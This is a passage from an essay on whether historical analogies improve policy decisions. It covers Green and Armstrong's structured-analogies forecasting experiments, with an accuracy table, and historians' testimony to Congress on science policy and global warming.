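The swine flu case cannot show that Neustadt and May's method works, because they took one of the method's main questions from that case. Any method looks good when its designers apply it to the failure that inspired it. A forecasting experiment gives more independent evidence, although it tested a different procedure.

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict what people would decide in eight conflicts. The experts listed as many analogies as they could, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each analogy's outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then worked out the forecast from these answers, so the experts could not just rely on their first impressions.

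| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts without help | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The chance figure comes from Innovations Report's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, an article about a companion study. In that study, Green and Armstrong (2004) compared 106 forecasts by unaided experts with 169 by novices, again for eight real conflicts, and found that the experts did little better than the novices. The experts were also no more accurate when they felt confident. According to INFORMS's release on the study, they were right in 28 percent of the 68 forecasts they felt sure of and 41 percent of the 35 they doubted, though with so few forecasts that difference could easily be chance.

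An increase from 32 to 46 percent means one more correct forecast in every seven. That is a worthwhile gain for an exercise that needs only a list of past cases, but more than half of the forecasts were still wrong. Working together did not make the experts more accurate. Eight conflicts are a small sample, however many experts judge them, because one unusual conflict affects all the forecasts about it.

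The 60 percent figure warrants more caution because experts were not randomly assigned to have two analogies and direct experience. Those who had both may have been better forecasters or faced easier conflicts. Among experts who did not use the procedure, the more experienced did no better than the others, which suggests that experience alone does not explain the result.

All eight cases in the experiment were conflicts between people, so the results may not apply to forecasts about a technology. The experts also drew their analogies from memory and may have remembered mostly dramatic cases. Using a list of cases chosen before anyone looked at their outcomes might produce better forecasts, but Green and Armstrong did not test this.

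### Historians as advisers

Governments could also ask historians to check analogies. Wang and Oreskes studied what happened when historians of science advised Congress, and found little sign that their advice changed policy. A House task force on science policy commissioned a history of the subject in 1985 and heard from several historians. One of them, Alex Roland, said that scientists should stop presenting pure science as if it were research with practical benefits, and that the government should support it openly for its own sake, as it does the arts. Most members of the task force said they appreciated the historians' help, but Wang and Oreskes found no evidence that any of the members changed their minds.

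Naomi Oreskes had a more discouraging experience in December 2006, when she testified to a Senate committee whose chairman had called global warming a hoax. The Republicans had chosen three witnesses and the Democrats two, and senators mostly questioned their own side's witnesses or made speeches. Oreskes quoted a 1965 message to Congress in which President Lyndon Johnson said that burning fossil fuels was changing the atmosphere worldwide. She thought one Republican senator looked slightly surprised.

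These examples are weak evidence about the value of historical advice, because the historians spoke at public hearings, where many politicians had already taken a position. Historians may have more influence when they work for a committee or agency before it decides. Wang and Oreskes note that several historians have done so through a fellowship that places scholars in congressional offices, but they do not measure the results.

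Califano asked for the swine flu study because he wanted lessons he could use. Neustadt and Fineberg gave him a detailed account and a list of questions for the next pandemic threat. Under a 2004 draft of the government's pandemic plan, officials were to make clear what they did not know and re-evaluate programmes regularly, according to History News Network. Federal officials also said that next time they would not use a vaccine until there were signs of a pandemic. That is close to what Alexander had asked for, although officials could have learned the same lesson from the failure without reading the study.
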